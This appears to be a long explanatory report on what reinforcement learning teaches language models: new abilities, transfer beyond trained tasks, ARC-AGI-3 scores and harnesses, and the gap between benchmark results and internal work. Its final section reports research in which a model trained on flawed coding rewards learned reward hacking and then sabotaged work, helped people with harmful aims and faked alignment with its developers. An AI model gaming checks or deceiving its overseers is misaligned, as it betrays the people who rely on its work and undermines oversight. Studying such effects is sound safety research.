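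However, larger groups don't find more successes for the same compute. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 40% of groups of 512 attempts will include a success, compared with 1.6% of groups of 16, but each larger group needs 32 times as many attempts. Part of the benefit also came from the chips generating attempts about twice as fast in large groups. Overall, about 11,000 GPU-hours raised scores by 1.3 to 2.2 points, and on a few tests neither method helped consistently. This is evidence that a model can improve at least slightly after reaching a plateau.

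### Starting from no successes

A more direct test is to train on problems that the base model never solves. Sun and colleagues built such problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories, so no model's training text could have contained solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept tapes that contained a given sequence of colours and reject all others.

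Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RL with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The team then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program handled correctly. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely, but those few successes were enough for training with the pass-or-fail reward to work. The model seemed to improve little for roughly another 450 steps, and then its score suddenly jumped. The final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

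Pass@k can never prove that a base model lacks an ability, because the next attempt might succeed. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and all 12,800 failed, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in 4,000, so the ability could have been present but extremely rare. Even so, an increase from at most one in 4,000 to nearly 100% is much larger than the changes Yue and colleagues observed, and the result is a new ability for anyone using the model.

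The method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never solved one. Practice on easier puzzles helped only when they were of the right kind. Training on recognizing colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, but training on equally difficult puzzles that treated colours as binary numbers did not. A developer who wants to teach a model abilities its base model lacks may therefore need to find a suitable training approach for each kind of problem.

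### Old skills in new combinations

The model that learned Manufactoria could already write programs and follow instructions, so it may have learned a new way to combine those skills. Researchers also disagree about whether RL can teach such combinations.

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, trained models on separate mathematical skills and then tested them on problems that needed two skills at once. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed to combine them. Sun and colleagues got much better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained a model separately on features such as gravity and moving walls, and it then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features, compared with almost none before RL. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can often join two working pieces, while a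 mathematics problem may need a new idea to connect them. In both studies, models stayed near zero on problems that required a different strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. With RL, the model learned to solve chains of three to five problems if it had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier finding by Yuan, Chen and others that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. One possible explanation is that the model in the earlier study occasionally combined skills successfully by itself, which gave RL something to reinforce.

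On long tasks, it is hard to distinguish adding an ability from improving an existing one. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 500-step task right 90% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would finish the whole task about once in 10^23 attempts. If RL made each step 99.9% reliable, the model would finish 61% of the time. It would have learned no new kind of step, but it could now finish a task that it couldn't have finished before in any practical number of attempts. RL couldn't start with the 500-step task, because in practice every attempt would fail, but it could build up reliability on shorter ones.

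### When each result appears

Cheng and colleagues found that RL reduced the number of problems a model could solve in many attempts on one test and increased it on another. After RL on mathematics alone, Qwen3-14B solved fewer 2024 AIME problems than its base model when given 1,024 attempts, but more when given one. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. The direction of the change also depended on the training data and the base model. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the change on one coding test, and the same mathematics training had opposite effects on Qwen and Google's Gemma when they were given 1,024 attempts at the 2025 AIME.

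Their mathematical model explains how this can happen even if RL never creates a new method. It treats an answer as a choice of method followed by an attempt to carry it out, and assumes that RL changes how often the model chooses each method. With 1,024 attempts, the outcome depends mostly on problems that the model solves about once in 1,000 tries. The model solves more or fewer of these depending on whether RL makes the methods for them more or less common. A rise or fall in pass@k after RL therefore doesn't prove whether RL can add new abilities.

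Worked solutions from a stronger model can also change the result. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then ran three rounds in which they found problems at the edge of each model's ability, showed it the stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and continued with RL. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models. The solutions supplied information that the models lacked, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone, but Cai and colleagues needed solutions to very few problems.

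Yue and colleagues' result thus tends to appear when the base model can already solve most of the test problems within a few hundred attempts and RL uses a narrow set of tasks with pass-or-fail rewards. RL is more likely to extend what a model can solve when the base model rarely succeeds but gets its first successes with help such as partial credit, suitable easier tasks or a few worked examples. A better base model also helps, because it occasionally succeeds where a weaker one never does. RL can therefore teach a model to solve problems that the base model can't solve in a few hundred attempts, but only if developers find a way to produce those first successes.

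It is unclear how often frontier developers manage this. The open experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and most tested short problems with one final answer. OpenAI and Anthropic train much more capable models on long tasks, but the details are not public. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pre-training loss, which is compatible with either view. OpenAI could learn more by giving the underlying base model several thousand attempts at coding problems that o3 solves. On tasks with hundreds of steps, that test would be inconclusive, because the base model would almost certainly fail every time whether or not RL had taught o3 anything new.

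## How far do gains carry beyond the trained tasks?

Developers can score attempts at only part of the work they want models to do, so the value of RL depends on how well its gains carry over to the rest. New problems of the kind the model practised, such as next year's mathematics exam, are the most similar to its training. Other subjects with checkable answers are less similar, such as coding when the model trained on mathematics. Open-ended work is the least similar, because the goal may be vague and no program can judge the result. Amodei expects gains to reach all of these as training broadens, while Sutskever suspects that they fade quickly as tasks differ more from the training.

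### New problems and changed rules

Gains carry over more easily to new problems of the kind used in training than to other tasks. Khatri and colleagues saw scores rise predictably on held-out problems, but the model that Yue and colleagues trained gained almost twice as much on its training problems as on new ones.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) went slightly further in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by changing the rules of a familiar task between training and testing. (SFT is supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.) In one example, the model has to combine four playing cards by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a queen, a 2, an ace and a 4, the model could make 24 under the training rule with 10 × 2 + 4 × 1. Under the test rule, the same calculation gives 28, so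 the model has to find a different one, such as 12 + 4 × (2 + 1).

Models trained by RL did better than finetuned ones when the rules changed, both in a card game and in a navigation task. They also did better when the look of the tasks changed.

A likely explanation for the difference is that RL changes a model less than imitation does, so the model keeps more of its existing ability to follow instructions. The reward doesn't explain the difference, because treating every queen as 10 earned full marks throughout training, just as running to the right did in CoinRun. The model therefore had no reason to check the rule each time.

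### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains carry over from mathematics to less closely related tasks. In controlled experiments, models trained on mathematics with RL improved on a wider range of tasks than those trained with SFT, and kept more of their other abilities.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same mathematics problems and worked solutions. In RL, the models made about two passes over 48,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem per pass. For SFT, they used 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The researchers then gave the models 18 tests, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table shows eight of the 18, with scores in per cent.

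| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Gemma, before | Gemma, RL | Gemma, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
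| ToolUse (calling a program correctly) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| WildGuardTest (knowing what to refuse) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 24.5 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 48.9 |

Mathematics RL clearly affected performance in other subjects, but not in a consistent direction. On 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the tests after the same training, so a developer couldn't predict from Qwen's results which of Gemma's abilities would improve.

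SFT did much more damage. It lowered Gemma's score on every test outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of the 14. But it also raised Qwen's AIME score by far more than RL did, and Qwen's GPQA-Diamond score too, presumably because the worked solutions came from a stronger model. A developer who cares about only one subject might accept the losses elsewhere.

Qwen's second run mixed coding problems with the mathematics, which shows how much direct practice adds. On LiveCodeBench, training on mathematics alone produced a gain of 5.9 points, and the coding problems added only 1.4. On CodeContests, another programming test, mathematics alone produced a gain of 2.6 points and the coding problems added 6.6. Mathematics training therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain on LiveCodeBench and under a third on CodeContests.

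The effect of coding on mathematics was larger. The mixed run trained on slightly fewer mathematics problems over the same number of steps, yet it scored 46.2% on AIME, against 33.1% for mathematics alone. It also did better on the other three mathematics tests. Coding practice may have taught the model something useful for mathematics. Another possible explanation is that the coding reward provided better feedback, because it gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. Each kind of training was run only once, so some of the difference could also be luck.

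### Why some tasks gain

One explanation for the gains is that the model has already learned most of the skills it needs in pre-training. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared RL across six domains. Practising other domains readily improved the model's performance in mathematics, coding and science, which pre-training text covers well. For logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that text, the model mostly had to practise the domain itself to improve.

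This fits Pachocki's account of latent ability. If a base model was trained on thousands of chemistry textbooks, learning to reason carefully about algebra may be enough to improve its chemistry. That learning can't do the same for a kind of puzzle the model has hardly seen. But mathematics, coding and science all involve long chains of exact steps leading to one answer, and this similarity could also explain part of the pattern.

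Some of the gains in the table are probably less impressive than they look. Qwen's score on CoQA rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after RL on mathematics problems, which are unlikely to teach a model reading comprehension. RL may mainly have taught Qwen to stop once it has answered the question. CoQA scores are based on how closely the model's words match a short expected answer, and a base model tends to keep writing after it has answered, which lowers its score even if the answer is right.

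Answer format can also lower scores. On HaluEval, which requires a "Yes" or "No" judgement, both finetuned models scored 0.0%. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so lost knowledge alone can't explain the result. The models must almost always have failed to give an answer that the scoring program accepted.

In a clearer example from ToolUse, the model has to request five facts about axolotls from a program by writing a correctly formatted call. Qwen did this before training. After mathematics RL, it wrote the same correct call but added a request for the program's output, a made-up continuation of the exchange and a repeat of the call. The scoring program marked the answer wrong because of these additions. Qwen could still write the call, so a little practice with the format might restore the score.

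### Why others lose

Cheng and colleagues' theory of how RL shifts a model's choice of methods can also explain the losses, because the shift carries over from one task to another. In the simplest case, with one training problem, the probability of choosing a method on a new task is proportional to:

old probability × (growth on the training problem)^c

"Growth" is the method's probability on the training problem after RL divided by its probability before. The exponent c measures how much the model's internal representations of the two tasks overlap.

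Suppose a model works step by step on half of its attempts at both the training task and a new task, and answers immediately on the other half. RL on the training task then raises the share of step-by-step attempts on that task to 90%, or 1.8 times the original share, and cuts immediate answers to 10%, or 0.2 times the original share. The effect on the new task depends on how much the two tasks overlap.

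| Overlap with the training problem (c) | Works step by step on the new task | Answers immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

The training improves the model on new tasks that need step-by-step working, but makes it worse on tasks that need an immediate answer. More overlap between the training and the new task makes the effect larger. Whether the effect is good depends on which methods the new task needs and which ones the model preferred at the start, so Qwen and Gemma could react differently to the same problems.

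The theory assumes that the model's internal representations stay fixed during training, which is unrealistic for a large network. It can still explain why SFT does more damage than RL. RL strengthens every method that leads to correct answers without changing their relative probabilities, while SFT strengthens only the methods in the worked solutions. Gemma was trained to imitate a model from a different family, so its behavior probably had to change more than Qwen's.

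Howard Chen and others conclude in *Retaining by Doing* (2026) that training on the model's own attempts is a major reason why RL causes less forgetting. A model already gives its own attempts a fairly high probability, so training needs only small adjustments to make the good ones more likely.

### More practice at the same tasks

Cheng and colleagues measured scores throughout the mathematics-only run, so their fitted lines allow a rough check of whether extra RL on a fixed set of problems helps mainly with those problems.

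| Test | Points gained per doubling of mathematics RL compute |
|---|---|
| 2024 AIME (mathematics) | 3.9 |
| 2025 AIME (mathematics) | 2.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 3.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 0.9 |

Planning improved about as quickly as mathematics, while coding improved more slowly. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, though, and part of the planning gain may come from format. The team also didn't fit such lines for the tests on which Qwen got worse. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the view that models learn only what they are trained on. It is compatible with Sutskever's milder version, since all five tests have answers that a program can check.

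### Games without instructions

Mathematics and coding are poor tests of how models handle unfamiliar tasks, because pre-training covers both well. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to avoid this problem. It is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135.

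Every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. The top score was 0.37% according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and 0.50% in ARC Prize's revised results. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | ARC Prize's own harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
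| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Scores rose quickly partly because of how they are calculated. For each level, ARC Prize takes the second-best of ten first-time players as its human baseline, divides that player's number of actions by the model's, and squares the result. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns no bonus. A model that solves a level scores 4% if it uses five times as many actions as the baseline, 25% if it uses twice as many, and 63% if it uses 1.26 times as many. A model that solved every level could therefore go from 25% to 63% just by using fewer actions. But scores were near zero at launch, which means the early models solved almost nothing.

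Much of the remaining difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

OpenAI had pressed for this kind of change. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but ruled out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark.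 OpenAI reported a tripling, but the 7.8% and 38.3% in the table differ almost fivefold, so the two figures may not cover the same set of games.

Changing the harness raised Astra's score more than longer reasoning did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter. Raising the effort to the maximum on the Standard harness added only 24 points, bringing the score to 62.7%. That score is better for comparing models from different companies, because the Standard harness has no provider-specific settings. The Provider Adapter's 99.9% is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people also remember their recent actions.

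Chollet has good reason to restrict custom software. With a harness built by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. On the public demonstration games, harnesses in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored from 5.2% to 95.3%. The highest-scoring harness was one whose makers had built in as much human intelligence as they could.

### Better learning or practice at the genre?

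Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is strong evidence against the claim that models need far more practice than people to learn anything new. In unfamiliar games, it wrote down the rules as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, and by that definition the result is an improvement, at least in how Astra learns within a game. The action count includes only actions that change the game, not the computation Astra did before each move.

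However, the games share a format that has been public since March. Anyone can play the 25 demonstration games, so a developer could have built hundreds of similar ones and trained a model on them without seeing the test games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, whose score was the first large increase. ARC Prize credited that score to stronger logical reasoning, but Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hasn't explained the gain.

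As a check, the same article reports results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning maintains. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with two other models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Witness is also one person's benchmark, and the result doesn't apply to Astra.

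Outsiders can't separate the possible causes of the rise because they all changed within six months. Between March and September, OpenAI improved its base models and presumably its RL, and may have added practice games. ARC Prize also began reporting scores with preserved reasoning. A better general learner and a model with a lot of practice at puzzle games could both score 99.9%. The test also can't measure much further progress once a model scores that high.

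OpenAI could check whether Astra's advantage comes from training on similar games by training a copy without any game-like RL environments and testing it again. Outsiders would need to test Astra on new games in several unpublished formats, where a model trained on the genre should lose much of its advantage.

### Research tasks inside the companies

A program can score every level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, but ordinary work is messier. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI looks much less impressive on ordinary work than on benchmarks. He compares benchmark results with data on how well models do the research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give them.

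METR's best-known benchmark measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. At an 80% success rate, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of four hours in early 2026. Models reach 80% success on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, by Naam's reading of the companies' figures. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

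Naam then compares those lengths with predictions from benchmarks for newer models. Forecasters have noticed that METR's time horizon at 80% success doubles with about every five points on the ECI. Predictions based on that pattern are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than its figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times longer than its figure.

The internal figures are short partly because they use an 80% success threshold. METR found that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, four times its horizon at 80%. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's internal tasks, its models would complete half of those that take about an hour.

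Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's lengths are the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and METR has estimated that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's lengths reflect its own researchers' speed, this could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. If horizons double every four months, that would shrink the gap from 20 months to about seven.

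Naam accepts this caveat but thinks the gap is too large for it to explain. His better evidence is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Even if a constant difference between experts and ordinary programmers could explain the size of the gap, it could not explain why the gap is growing.

Benchmark designers and RL developers both choose tasks that a program can score, so models may be improving fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Measurements showing limited transfer to other work would then support Sutskever's complaint that models get high test scores but make elementary mistakes at work.

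The gap could also widen because of the tasks the researchers chose, since people give a better model harder work. If a 30-minute task in October was more difficult than a 30-minute task in June, the success rate could stay level while the model improved. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks are fixed. OpenAI could check for this effect by giving its newest model a sample of the tasks that staff assigned in June.

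Anthropic has pointed out other differences between benchmarks and its customers' use of Claude. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, the company compares METR's figure of nearly five hours for one model with the length of Claude's turns in its coding product, 99.9% of which last less than about 42 minutes. METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude runs. METR's tests also have no human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas users interrupt Claude and Claude stops to ask them questions. A turn may therefore be short because the user wanted to check the work, even if the model could have continued.

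Success on short tasks can still be valuable if researchers assign enough of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much models speed up AI development. METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Naam, METR estimated that the company's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. However, Anthropic required METR to redact the most compelling evidence, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

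The fairest comparison would time the same people on both kinds of task. If OpenAI's researchers did METR's tasks, both sets of task lengths would be on the same scale, and any remaining gap would be due to the work or the model.

### When bad habits spread

Training can also spread unwanted behaviour beyond the trained tasks. After RL on mathematics, Qwen became less accurate at judging which requests to refuse, although none of its training problems concerned refusals. Its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 66.3% on one test and from 29.4% to 21.0% on another.

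MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, studied a more serious case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pre-trained model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by RL in coding environments with flawed scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaws. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, in ways that no task had rewarded. It sometimes sabotaged work, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, or pretended to share its developers' goals.

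Pre-training probably explains the spread. In human writing, characters who cheat in one setting often behave badly in others, so training that makes cheating more likely may make other bad behaviour more likely too. One of the team's remedies, telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, supports this explanation. The model kept exploiting the scoring but misbehaved much less elsewhere. The reward was the same with or without this message, so the difference must have come from what the cheating meant in context.

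The experiment shows that RL on a narrow set of tasks can change a model's behaviour very broadly. It was set up to produce cheating, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Such a broad change is easier to explain for a habit than for a new skill, which the model can't yet perform. A base model was trained on text about deception and can already imitate it, so RL only has to make that behaviour more frequent, as in Cheng and colleagues' account of methods.

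Safety training also carried over only partly. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in longer tasks where it used tools. Testing it only in chat would have missed the remaining misbehavior.
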